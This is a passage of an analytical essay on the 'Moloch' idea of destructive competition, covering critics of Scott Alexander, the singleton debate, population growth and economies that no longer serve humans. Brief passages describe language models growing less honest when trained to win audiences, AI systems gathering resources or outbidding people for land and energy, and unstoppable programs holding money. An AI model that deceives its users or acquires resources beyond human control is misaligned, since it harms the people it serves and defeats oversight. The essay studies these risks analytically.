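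Wilberg's model fits the rats and the cancer cells well. It fits less well with the dollar auction, where a person who understands the rules can refuse to bid, and with the casinos, where nobody displaces the critics. The traps also need different remedies. A warning is enough to save people from a dollar auction, and a contract with penalties could clean up the lake, but to save the artistic rats, someone would have to control how every rat on the island breeds, forever. Only a trap like the rats' requires anything like a Gardener, so the everyday examples, though numerous, support Alexander's conclusion less than they seem to.

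### Do the traps depend on selfish people?

One libertarian blogger answered the essay point by point and argued that Alexander treats people as entirely selfish, when a little concern for others is often enough to escape the traps he describes. In the essay's country of electric shocks, the blogger argued, somebody would admit over dinner that the rules were mad. Their family would not kill them for it but would tell friends, and before long everyone would know that everyone else agreed.

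Alexander's best example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. If they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, whatever the others do. Once more than 300 owners have switched off their filters, even they earn less than the $700 they would earn if every farm ran one.

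The owners could escape by signing a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign and that lets a court fine anyone who cheats. Each owner has a reason to sign, because he can expect $700 if he does and earns nothing if he refuses. The blogger concedes that a stubborn owner might demand payment for his signature, and leaves the courts to decide whether that owner had any right to pollute.

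Alexander would dispute little of this. He describes the active ingredients of government as agreements plus enforcement, and adds that guilds, schools and friendships can supply them too. His argument also requires less selfishness than his critic supposes, since the garment makers go bankrupt because they are nice. The objection is stronger against the last four examples, where behaving well ruins nobody. One reader suggested that a scientist could gradually raise standards, while sacrificing almost nothing, by praising colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average.

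The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of Joseph Henrich and Robert Frank. Henrich studies how cultures evolve norms of cooperation. Frank argues that emotions such as guilt can benefit people by making them trustworthy partners.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through all fourteen of the essay's examples and found that most turn out better in practice than the essay describes. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most cells are not cancerous, and the United States complains that its allies spend too little on their armies. Mowshowitz argues that such consistently good outcomes are not luck. He thinks that real competition is hardly ever perfect, and that people who give up everything they value usually do so to impress others who have done the same, not because it is efficient.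 He admits that he hasn't yet justified this last claim.

This is a fair correction to the essay's pessimism about the present. It is a much weaker objection to the essay's forecast, because Alexander also thinks the present is unusually safe and expects technology to change that. Mowshowitz accepts that defying Moloch one day at a time would not work against a superhuman AI.

### Could anyone trust the Gardener?

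Before he reaches the Gardener, Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition and so has no incentive to sacrifice anything. Several readers objected that no such monarch has existed. A king needs generals, officials and tax collectors, and must keep them happier than a rival would. Stalin had to hold on to the army and the party. A king also competes with other kings, so he faces the same pressure as other governments to arm and to cut taxes.

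An AI that did its own policing would not need generals, so this objection applies more to kings than to the Gardener. But freedom from incentives doesn't make a ruler good, as Alexander acknowledges with the example of the Roman emperor Caligula. He writes that central control risks producing a Stalin and that freedom makes multipolar traps certain, and he calls the choice between them a really hard problem.

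In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that by the end Alexander has picked a side and will "risk Stalin, at least substantially". Carlsmith sees an awkward resemblance between people who want their own values to govern the universe and the paper-clip machine they fear. On this way of thinking, seizing control of everything is fine as long as the right values win. Carlsmith thinks that pluralism, individual rights and checks on power partly reflect hard lessons about rulers who were sure of their own goodness. He thinks these lessons are easy to forget when people see every agent as a set of goals competing for resources.

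The danger is worse because the Gardener's control would be permanent. Human tyrants die, lose wars or face revolts, but Alexander's Gardener could prevent any challenge for ever. If its makers got human values slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake later. Alexander cannot easily give up this permanence, because any gap in the Gardener's control would let competition back in.

Carlsmith also doubts that the choice is as stark as Alexander makes it. It depends on how much of a disadvantage goodness is, how well beings smarter than humans would coordinate without a ruler, and where an unrestrained economy would lead. He also notices that Alexander seems to have some faith in goodness after all. Alexander's essay ends with Elua, a god borrowed from Jacqueline Carey's *Kushiel* novels. Elua is the god of love, art and "all soft and fragile things", and he somehow keeps surviving while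 his enemies meet with accidents. Carlsmith asks where goodness would get such power if it is only one set of preferences among many.

### The Goddess of Everything Else

Alexander offered something like an answer a year later in a fable, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). The Goddess of Cancer creates life and gives it a single command, "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". Her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows the first cells a vision of birds and dolphins. The cells long for what they see, but reply that they can only multiply. She tells them that if they multiply with devotion, they will come to serve her. The cells join together into animals, reach new islands and outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp.

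The same thing happens to animals, which form packs and hives, and then to human tribes, which form civilisations. Each time, the Goddess of Cancer tempts individuals to exploit their group, through tumours, theft or tyranny, and sets the groups against one another. Cooperation survives because groups that cooperate outcompete groups that don't, so competition produces much of what Alexander wanted to protect from it in 2014.

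*Unpacking Jonah Wilberg's Goddess of Everything Else* suggests two ways this could work. One is that players meet repeatedly. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds with the same scores as before, and the cooperators now cooperate only until their partner defects, then defect too. Two of these conditional cooperators earn 30 each, whereas a defector who meets one earns 14. Once conditional cooperators make up more than about 6% of the population, they do better than the defectors and spread.

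The other way is cooperation among kin, who are likely to behave alike. This would come easily to Hanson's clans of identical copies. But the clans would still compete with one another, and a clan whose members cooperate perfectly might have no use for art. The fable includes beehives and anthills among the goddess's gifts, but ants cooperate a great deal without most of the things on Alexander's list. The fable is better at explaining why competition can produce teamwork than why it would preserve love or philosophy.

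At the end of the fable, people rewrite their genomes and escape Darwinian evolution. The goddess tells them that they no longer have any drive to conquer, and they spread across the stars. One reader thought this sounded more like the other goddess's work. If a few settlers still wanted to multiply as fast as they could, their descendants would come to dominate unless someone stopped them. But the goddess's vision of this future includes "omnibenevolent angels" who rule over everyone, so Alexander had not given up on the Gardener.

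### "Moloch" in the AI debate

The word has since been used more loosely. In a discussion of Moloch on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, covered topics including social media companies and the difference between healthy and unhealthy competition. The entry *Moloch* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would gain if they all changed together.

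Several of the 2025 and 2026 posts listed under that entry are about AI races, including the one between the United States and China, or about ways to catch developers who misreport what their computing hardware is doing. Such checks would matter for the same reason as the court in the fish farmers' contract. Two rivals who both want to slow down can agree to do so only if each can tell whether the other is cheating.

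Others use the name "Moloch" for what competition does to a single AI system. In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou described "Moloch's Bargain", in which language models became more successful with audiences but less honest, even when instructed to stay truthful. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, asks why anyone would call this a bargain with Moloch. Alexander's essay supplies a reason, since his Moloch always offers power in exchange for what people love most. But in El and Zou's case, training a model to win customers or votes can make it less honest without any rival displacing it.

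## What holds destructive competition back, and can it last?

If competition removes whatever doesn't help people compete, it should have removed art and leisure long ago. Alexander offers four restraints on competition to explain why they survive: spare resources, the limits of the human body, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination.

### Spare resources and the dream time

Alexander compares the present to the time just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor. The first animals to reach the carcass have more food than they can eat, so for a while they have little reason to compete. Then the faster breeders multiply until the food runs out, and life becomes desperate again. In his view, people are still at the early stage, when they can spend time on music without losing their livelihoods to those who don't.

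He took this view of the present from Hanson's 2009 blog post *This is the Dream Time*. The title refers to the Aboriginal Australian dreamtime, which set the values and laws of the society that followed. Hanson argues that the economy cannot grow faster than the population for ever. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁰ in 23,000 years and about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. People can arrange the same atoms in more valuable ways, but hardly without limit.

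An end to economic growth would make people poor only if population caught up with the economy. Hanson expects it to, because groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons grow much faster than their neighbours. "Unless strong central controls prevent it", he writes, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and push incomes down close to subsistence. One commenter thought such controls likely, because rulers would restrict reproduction wherever it caused them trouble.

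Most of Hanson's post is about beliefs. People are now rich enough to act on false ideas without suffering much for it. He thinks their hunting ancestors lacked this freedom and their distant descendants will lack it too, though he expects the descendants to be basically happy.

Technology produced the present surplus, but Alexander expects it to use that surplus up, because minds that can copy themselves can multiply to fill any amount of spare hardware.

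### The limits of bodies

A slave owner who stopped feeding his slaves or letting them sleep would soon get less work out of them. Competition between cruel owners therefore stops short of the worst treatment, even if none of them cares about the slaves. Like Hanson, Alexander notes that owners often rewarded slaves for skilled work. He cites the historian John Moes on ancient slaves who earned wages or bought their freedom.

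Alexander lists inventions that weaken this protection. Drugs can keep a worker awake or calm, satellite tracking makes escape harder, and robots need neither food nor sleep. The list is one-sided, since inventions can also make good treatment cheaper. But it shows that the protection came from workers' physical limits, which engineers can change, rather than anyone's good will.

The slowness of human reproduction is another limit of this kind, and copying would remove it.

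### Customers and voters

Some competition rewards people for giving others what they want. Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that would sacrifice anything to beat its rivals. But if its coffee gets too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if it treats its workers too badly, they will leave.

This protection lasts only while the plantation needs its customers and workers and they know what it is doing. If a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing, the plantation gains by using it. If a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, the plantation can cut wages. If someone invents a cheaper robot picker, it can dismiss the workers. Automated firms might eventually do without human customers too. A rare bird that nests on the land never has this protection, because the plantation doesn't need it as a customer or a worker.

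Elections also hold destructive competition back, since politicians who want votes usually have to govern tolerably well. Alexander fears that better propaganda will make winning depend less on governing well. In the worst case, a ruling party could produce as much charisma as it liked and would not need to please anyone.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz responds to the pesticide example by pointing out that poisons do not keep getting into the coffee. One reason is that inspectors test food and courts punish firms that poison people. Firms' need to please customers protects those customers best where a government also punishes deception, so this restraint depends partly on coordination.

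### Agreements and enforcement

Alexander grants that the internet helps people find allies and organise. But he thinks coordination works only when the people coordinating hold most of the force, and they no longer would if an AI were stronger than all of them combined. He also worries that no future government could shut down untraceable ways of selling goods, even after a series of disasters with home-made weapons.

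Assadi finds more grounds for hope, beginning with a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated without a world government, for example when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

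Rivals who distrust each other have a harder time avoiding conflict. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could save many lives by giving it 60% of the land instead of fighting. But the extra land would make the first country stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Assadi suggests that each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it cheated, or that the two could jointly build a machine to enforce the treaty.

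Assadi also gives an example of how a verification machine could go wrong. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking code for a device that checks whether an object is a nuclear warhead. The winning program could make the device accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. He thinks it is too early to say whether technology will do more for honesty or for deception.

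### Why a little slack can help

Spare resources may last longer than Alexander's whale analogy implies, because some competitors do better in the long run if they have room to waste. Mowshowitz called this room "slack" in 2017 and defined it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *another look at slack* discusses how a constraint could fail to bind. For example, a grocery budget rules out most purchases for a poor shopper but makes no difference to someone who never comes close to spending it.

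Alexander took up the idea in *Studies on Slack* (2020), where he imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part increases the animal's need for food by 1%. If competition is so fierce that the least fit always die, an animal with only the first part dies, and eyes never evolve. If food is plentiful for a while, some animals with an incomplete eye survive, and their descendants can evolve the remaining parts. Some competition is still necessary, because otherwise the animals that can see would not spread.

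But no animal can choose gentler competition for itself, because its rivals would outbreed it. Slack that helps a group therefore needs something that binds every member. Alexander gives the example of universities, where competition between institutions can reduce competition inside them. A researcher who faces a review every year will publish five minor papers rather than start a project that may take a decade. A university that offers tenure protects the slow project, and if its researchers then make more discoveries, other universities have a reason to copy its rules.

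Japan's postwar car industry is another of his cases. Japanese tariffs gave Toyota time to develop better ways of making cars, and American tariffs were low enough for those cars to win customers once they were good. Bell Labs invented the transistor while its parent company had a monopoly on telephones. Xerox had a similar monopoly when its researchers developed much of the modern personal computer, but it was not the first company to sell one.

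Alexander also describes an experiment in which scientists rewarded groups of insects for keeping their numbers low, and the insects began eating one another's young. He offers this as a warning that selecting for restraint may produce something else. In the original study, of flour beetles in 1976, only some groups became more cannibalistic, while others limited their numbers in different ways.

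A reader of the essay objected that providing slack is easier than finding the right changes. Evolution can change an animal in hundreds of thousands of ways, and almost none of them lead to an eye. If only one change in a thousand is right at each of three steps, a random search will find the whole sequence once in a billion tries, however much food the animals have. On this view, Bell Labs succeeded because its managers knew roughly which inventions a telephone company could use.

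Even where Alexander is right, slack protects values only as a by-product. Universities that compete for discoveries have a reason to give a physicist ten free years, but only if enough physicists use the time for physics. If a cheaper arrangement produced the same discoveries, a university that kept tenure out of kindness would fall behind. On this argument, competitors have a reason to avoid the most short-sighted sacrifices, but not to keep art that never helps them compete.

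### How perfect is competition?

Mowshowitz gives a more general answer to Alexander in *Perfect Competition*, the sequel to *Moloch Hasn't Won*. He accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the thing people compete over, but argues that competition must be imperfect, since the world still contains plenty that people value.

Economists call competition perfect when a market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and no cost of entering or leaving, and meets several other conditions. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller who spends anything on kindness makes a loss. If even one condition fails, the price can stay higher and leave the seller some freedom. Mowshowitz chose farmers' markets as an example of how imperfect competition can be, then found them in search engine results as a standard example of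 nearly perfect competition.

Competition is even harsher in some markets. Airlines and ride-hailing companies have at times spent heavily to enter a market in the hope of dominating it later. When too many firms do this, they all lose money, and none can leave without giving up what it spent. Mowshowitz calls this "super-perfect competition", and it works in the same way as the dollar auction.

Mowshowitz also argues that very harsh systems tend to destroy themselves. People with nothing to spare stop maintaining roads and raising children, and when an invasion or a plague arrives, the order collapses and a looser one replaces it. This is a reason to expect misery to come and go, though it may not comfort people who live through the collapse. He concedes that a technologically mature world might have no such shocks to interrupt its slide towards perfect competition.

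His main argument shows that competition has been imperfect so far, but not that it must be perfect to erode values. The Patrons lost ground to the Savers even when they spent only a hundredth of their gains on art. Imperfect competition delays the loss of values, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly competitors multiply.

### Do large families take over?

Hanson's forecast of renewed poverty depends on people who want many children passing that wish on. Some evidence suggests they do. A 2001 study of Australian twins by Katherine Kirk and colleagues, which Bostrom cites, attributed about 39% of the variation in women's reproductive success to genes. Reproductive success was about 20% higher among Catholic women than among women of other religions, and 35% lower among graduates than among women with under seven years of schooling. Yet religion and education together explained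 only about 3% of the variation. These estimates describe one population in one period, and the same genes may matter less in others.

In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page modeled how inherited fertility would change population forecasts. The United Nations had assumed that birth rates in rich countries would settle near a fixed level. In Collins and Page's model they rise, because people from large families tend to have large families and so become a growing share of parents. The model predicts a larger world population than the United Nations expected. So far, however, birth rates in much of the rich world have kept falling.

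Children can also leave the group they were born into. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a movement of American Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they started as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half the population within three generations. The calculation is right if every child stays, but in their own article they said that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull lost that many, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents, and the movement would shrink.

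The table shows how much depends on this. In its example, a strict group starts as 1% of the population and has six children per couple, while everyone else has 1.6. Children who leave the group also go on to have 1.6 per couple.

| Generation | Population if 85% stay | Strict group's share | Population if 20% stay | Strict group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 82 | 3% | 82 | 0.7% |
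| 2 | 71 | 9% | 67 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 71 | 23% | 54 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 94 | 45% | 44 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 168 | 64% | 36 | 0.2% |

A group with six children per couple grows only if more than a third of the children stay in it. About 85% of Amish children stay, and the number of Amish in North America has risen from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000. So the rebound in the left half of the table is possible, but it takes more than a century, and the group must keep its customs throughout. The Hutterites, the standard example of a group that might outgrow everyone else, now have about half as many children per family as they did in the 1950s.

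### What historians make of the Malthusian trap

Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, argues in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that human societies have rarely stayed in a Malthusian trap like the one that catches Alexander's rats. He accepts Malthus's logic that if population grows exponentially and food supply only linearly for long enough, general poverty must follow. But Malthus wrote when Britain's death rate was falling and its birth rate had not yet followed, and he mistook a single burst of growth for a permanent condition. Devereaux expects world population to peak at about 10.5 billion later this century, and says farmers can already feed that many.

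Before industry, populations grew slowly enough that something usually interrupted them before they reached the limit, such as a plague, an invasion or a new farming method that raised it. Devereaux does see what he calls Malthusian interactions. For example, wages in Europe fell as the population grew before the Black Death, and often rose after it. But he points out that a society with 10% or 15% fewer people might have suffered the plague just as badly, so the deaths were not simply a result of overcrowding.

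He also shows that people in two societies with equally little food to spare can live very differently. A Roman with 3,000 calories a day might also have a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while someone with the same diet elsewhere lived in a thatched hut and had no pots. This matters for value erosion because comforts can survive at the limit of the food supply, as long as the people who have them don't have fewer children as a result.

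This evidence suggests that a return to poverty among biological humans would be slow and avoidable. It is much less reassuring about uploads. Devereaux's farmers had centuries before they reached the limit, but a population of copies that doubles every week would have months. Copying also avoids the Quiverfull problem that children may not share their parents' wish for large families, because a copy starts out wanting exactly what its original wanted, including more copies.

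### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents if selection turns against them. The first is to prevent rivals who care only about fitness from appearing. Checking copies for errors would not be enough, because minds would still change as they learned or combined modules in unforeseen ways. Preventing those changes would mean banning experiment and growth, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people already care most about getting ahead.

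He prefers the second way, which is to change what selection rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own faculties. Outsourcing is useful, so a ban would be wasteful, but a tax would confine it to the jobs where it brings the greatest benefit.

The example of the Savers and Patrons shows how small the tax could be. If both groups start equally rich, and a government taxes the Savers' gains at 5% and gives the money to the Patrons to reinvest, each group's wealth grows by a factor of 1.95 per period, instead of 2 for the Savers and 1.9 for the Patrons. The two groups stay equally rich, and the Patrons' art continues.

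Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that it would be enough for people who value art to pay for it themselves. Powerful rivals might steal their property or buy favourable laws. Their values, or their descendants', might drift over a long enough time. And a million people who all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future may each decide that their contribution is too small to matter, so nobody pays. To guard against drift, he suggests a pact in which an upload appoints a copy of itself to watch while it is being altered, with power to undo any change the original would have rejected.

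A tax in one country would not last. The country that shares its wealth between Savers and Patrons grows by a factor of 1.95 each period, and a neighbour with only Savers grows by a factor of 2. If they start with equal wealth, the first has 22% of their joint wealth after fifty periods and 7% after a hundred. Selection now acts on countries instead of people, which is why Bostrom thinks the policy needs a singleton.

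He considers whether the eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton. In a long war for resources, some of them could join the eventual winning side, and minds able to prove their motives and keep them from changing might make the alliance permanent. But an alliance that nobody could leave or defeat would already be a singleton, created by war. He adds that a singleton could be quite minimal, interfering only with developments that threatened its basic laws. It could extend those laws into space by giving every colonist a built-in wish to obey them and to pass the wish on.

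### The case against one

Bostrom ends the paper by warning that a singleton might reduce one risk but increase another, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that such a regime might be unusually stable because its subjects would have no other country to compare it with. Its rulers could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, so they could easily follow the rule "Avoid all change."

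Hanson objects that a world government would decay. As Assadi summarises the argument, organisms age, and firms, legal systems and large computer programs also seem to get worse with time. Competition limits this decay today by replacing old firms and states with new ones. Nothing would replace a world government, so its faults could keep accumulating. *Studies on Slack* supports Hanson by arguing that the rules that let universities or countries relax competition improve only when several universities or countries try different ones.

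Hanson now thinks that too little selection is already a problem. In *dreamtime drift*, written fifteen years after the original post, he says he had noticed that the world had fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them, but had overlooked how fast each culture was changing from within and how painful it might be to bring selection back. He would argue that even people who prefer present values to adaptive ones should want it back, because a culture that keeps drifting away from what works will eventually decline and lose those values anyway.

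The fear that a world government will decay partly conflicts with the fear that it will become a permanent tyranny. A government that decays until it collapses will stop oppressing people, but it will also stop holding off selection. Assadi notes that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. To do what Bostrom wants, a singleton would have to avoid decay, which would also make its mistakes permanent.

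A singleton may not be the only way to stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi argues that strong agreements between many powers could also do this, as could a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because no farmers could reach them. If future technology made every community as hard to conquer as a remote island, each could keep its customs whatever its neighbours did. Alexander assumes that no community could defend itself that well, but nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour attack or defence.

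Assadi uses the three possibilities to estimate the minimum chance that competition decides the future. If nothing else can stop competition, that chance is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, someone might give a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that agreements then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence has no lasting advantage after that. They should then put the chance that competition decides the future at 21% or more, assuming humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. Assadi gives no figures of his own, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the three will happen.

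He is less sure that anyone can do much about it. If competition has shaped history more than deliberate choices have, a deliberate attempt to end competition is also likely to fail. He suggests that agreements between countries may be a more promising goal than a world government.

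## Could an economy keep growing with no human customers?

Alexander's coffee plantation has to keep its coffee drinkable because people buy it. In his 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, he asked what would happen if firms stopped needing people even as customers. He called the result an ascended economy, one made up of automated firms, workers and investors that no longer serves people. When readers doubted that such an economy could exist, he defended the idea in a second post, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he said the philosopher Nick Land had inspired.

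### The battery company

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car and drives her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money or the product for some other reason.

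The company then replaces its inventor with a program that improves battery designs by trial and error, its workers with robots, and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, with excellent growth figures, but nobody would benefit.

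In the first version of the story, no humans are left by this stage, because keeping them is inefficient. The second version omits that detail, and the argument would still hold if people were alive but outside the economy.

Alexander thought ownership was already being automated. He pointed to the DAO, a leaderless investment fund whose members voted through software on where to put its money. Within a month of his post, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and took about a third of the money. But people could still overrule the software when they cared enough, and the developers and users of Ethereum, the network the fund ran on, rewrote the network's records to return the money.

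### A loop of steel and robots

Readers had most trouble with the last step, an economy with no human customers, because firms normally make things that somebody wants. Alexander answered with an example of two firms that supply each other. One uses robots to mine steel (strictly, iron ore), and the other uses the steel to build mining robots. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product, so the two could trade forever without another customer.

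The loop grows if each robot digs enough ore in its lifetime to make more steel than a new robot requires. Suppose a robot lasts a year, digs enough ore for 3 tonnes of steel and takes 2 tonnes to build. A hundred robots supply 300 tonnes, enough to build 150 robots for the next year, so the stock grows by 50% a year. If a robot takes 4 tonnes to build, 300 tonnes makes only 75 robots, and the stock shrinks by 25% a year.

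| Year | 2 tonnes per robot | 2 tonnes per robot, and people take a tenth of the steel | 4 tonnes per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 135 | 75 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 2,011 | 6 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 40,427 | 0 |

In the growing loop, both firms gain at any price between 2 and 3 tonnes of steel per robot. At 2.5 tonnes, the robot firm spends 2 tonnes to earn 2.5, and the steel firm spends 2.5 tonnes to get 3.

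In the middle column, a loop that gives people a tenth of its steel still grows by 35% a year, but after twenty years the closed loop, which gives them none, has eight times as many robots. This is the same value erosion as with the Savers and the Patrons, with human consumption in place of art. If both loops need the same ore, the closed loop will get most of it.

The mathematician John von Neumann published the general case in 1937. His model economy has any number of goods and any number of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others in fixed proportions. All output feeds further production. Workers appear only through the food and other necessities they use up, much as an engine uses fuel. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a highest rate at which it can grow while keeping all its goods in constant proportion. The growth factor is

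α = max over mixes of processes of min over goods (amount produced / amount used up)

The inner part means that the scarcest good limits growth. Suppose the robots also need chips, and the economy makes 1.5 times as much steel as it used the year before but only 1.1 times as many chips. It can grow by only 10% a year unless it moves some robots from mining to chip-making. It reaches its highest growth rate when no such move would raise the rate further. With steel and robots alone, α is 3/2.

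The model shows that growth without consumers is logically possible, but a real loop would be much harder to close. Machines would have to produce electricity, lubricants, spare parts and thousands of other goods without human help. The *Book Review* quotes Hanson on decades-old designs for factories that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. But an almost complete loop still depends on whoever supplies the missing parts. Alexander admitted that he didn't understand the economy well enough to say whether a self-sustaining loop could form, but he guessed that only one would be needed.

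### Factories that will not stop

Philip K. Dick had explored the idea earlier in his short story "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories built to supply people in wartime keep delivering goods after the war and use up resources that the survivors need. The survivors can't switch the factories off. They try to make two of them fight over scarce tungsten, but later find one scattering seeds that grow into tiny new factories. Dick's factories still have human customers, but the customers can no longer refuse deliveries.

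In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), posthuman beings called the Vile Offspring run an "Economy 2.0" that people can't understand or take part in. Alexander recalled that humans in the novel watched this economy from its edges, and he complained that Stross never explained how it worked.

### Why firms might go on serving people

Alexander raises the main objections himself. The first firms had to sell to people, because there were no other customers. Later firms sold to those firms, and so on, so every firm should serve people at least indirectly. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of firms that serves no one. He thinks a similar argument applies to ownership. People put up the money for the first firms, so even if firms own other firms many times over, the shareholders at the end of the chain should be human.

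This answers a claim in his own review that most customers are already firms, governments and other organisations. A bakery buys flour to sell bread, so its purchases still depend on people who eat.

If the objections are right, a loop could form only by accident. Alexander's example is a textbook on fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million because two booksellers' programs each set their price based on the other's. But nobody paid that price. Programs that react to one another can raise a number indefinitely, whereas the steel and robot firms need real steel left over each year.

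### How the links could break

Many small errors might also add up to an accident. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of firms between a mine and the nearest human customer, each serving the next slightly badly. If each layer passed on 99% of what the next one wanted, only 37% would survive a hundred layers. As a possible present-day case, he mentions plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders profit from tiny delays in the spread of prices. The 37% figure holds only if nobody corrects the errors along the way, but at every layer, a firm whose product doesn't suit its customers usually loses them.

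A more serious danger is that machines might hold property. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program that takes a small cut of each fare in digital currency and uses the money to pay anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the program would keep running. It could spend its money without a legal right to own anything, because whoever holds the password to a digital wallet can spend what is in it.

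People might also deliberately give machines their own aims. Alexander suggests a philanthropist could set up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. He doubts this would matter much, because if the charity held 0.1% of all money, people's wishes would still direct the other 99.9% of the economy.

The charity's 0.1% share can still grow if it reinvests more of its income than people do. Suppose it earns 10% a year and saves all of it for future mathematics, while people earn 10% and spend half of that income. The charity will own half of everything in about 150 years. American law already limits this kind of growth by requiring most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Paying out 5% would keep the charity's share at 0.1%, but the requirement works only for funds that the law can reach.

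Human ownership could also continue legally but stop mattering. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) analyse an economy in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, and describe three ways this could happen. A few people might own the whole AI industry and already have everything they want, so nearly all its returns go into more AI. AI systems might gather resources as a means to other goals. Or a government or charity might run the system for everyone's benefit. In the first case, people are still the last shareholders, as Alexander expected, but hardly any of the output reaches them.

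Alexander did not expect this future, which he thought "nowhere near weird enough". He thought a superintelligent AI would probably change everything before anyone could build an economy around it. He considered an ascended economy likely only if AI improved gradually, as Hanson assumed, but AI rather than copied human minds did the work. AI has since spread through the economy as a product that firms buy and use, which is closer to those conditions than to a sudden leap inside one laboratory.

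### Sharing land and energy with machines

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar result with standard economic models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they assume that factories can produce workers, as in Hanson's growth model. They find that the economy can then grow exponentially by accumulating more of everything, even if nobody invents anything new.

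In the simplest case, adding machine workers doesn't reduce wages. Equipment multiplies along with them, so a human worker still produces as much as before, although human wages shrink towards zero as a share of total income. But wages fall if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, and the landowners collect the gains. A government could in principle tax the landowners and compensate every worker without slowing growth, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

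Von Neumann's model assumes that natural resources are unlimited. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that people use about a thousandth of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun. The true figure is closer to a ten-thousandth, but even from that starting point, an economy whose energy use grew by 50% a year would need all of that energy after 23 years.

All of this assumes that people own the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what would happen if people did not. At first, people would gain from trading with AI entities that mostly needed things like silicon. As those entities multiplied, they would price people out of land and energy, as Moravec's robot firms do. The population could then decline without people starving, if many decided they could not afford children.

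*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats both people and machines as agents that supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. It considers every combination of human and machine numbers that the economy could sustain. Each unproductive machine leaves less for people, but if machines are productive enough, having some of them allows more people to live. One sustainable combination has no people at all. As Korinek puts it in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "An economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible."

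Machines could lawfully move the economy towards having no human customers, by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also do it by trickery or force. Korinek gives the example of computer viruses, which take over resources without owning them and without being conscious.

He thinks the process may already have started, and treats Google and Facebook as early artificial agents that absorb resources by building server farms. This is less convincing, because those companies built server farms to show people videos, messages and advertisements. If everything that machines use counts as their own consumption, we can't distinguish a data centre that serves people from one that serves only other machines.

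To protect people, Korinek and Stiglitz propose a human "reservation", in which people keep permanent rights to some land and energy and may not sell them to AI entities. Without the ban on selling, machines might outbid every human buyer, and an impatient owner would accept. But someone would have to enforce the reservation, and Korinek and Stiglitz say that people might be no more able to assert property rights over a far more intelligent AI than a two-year-old is over adults.

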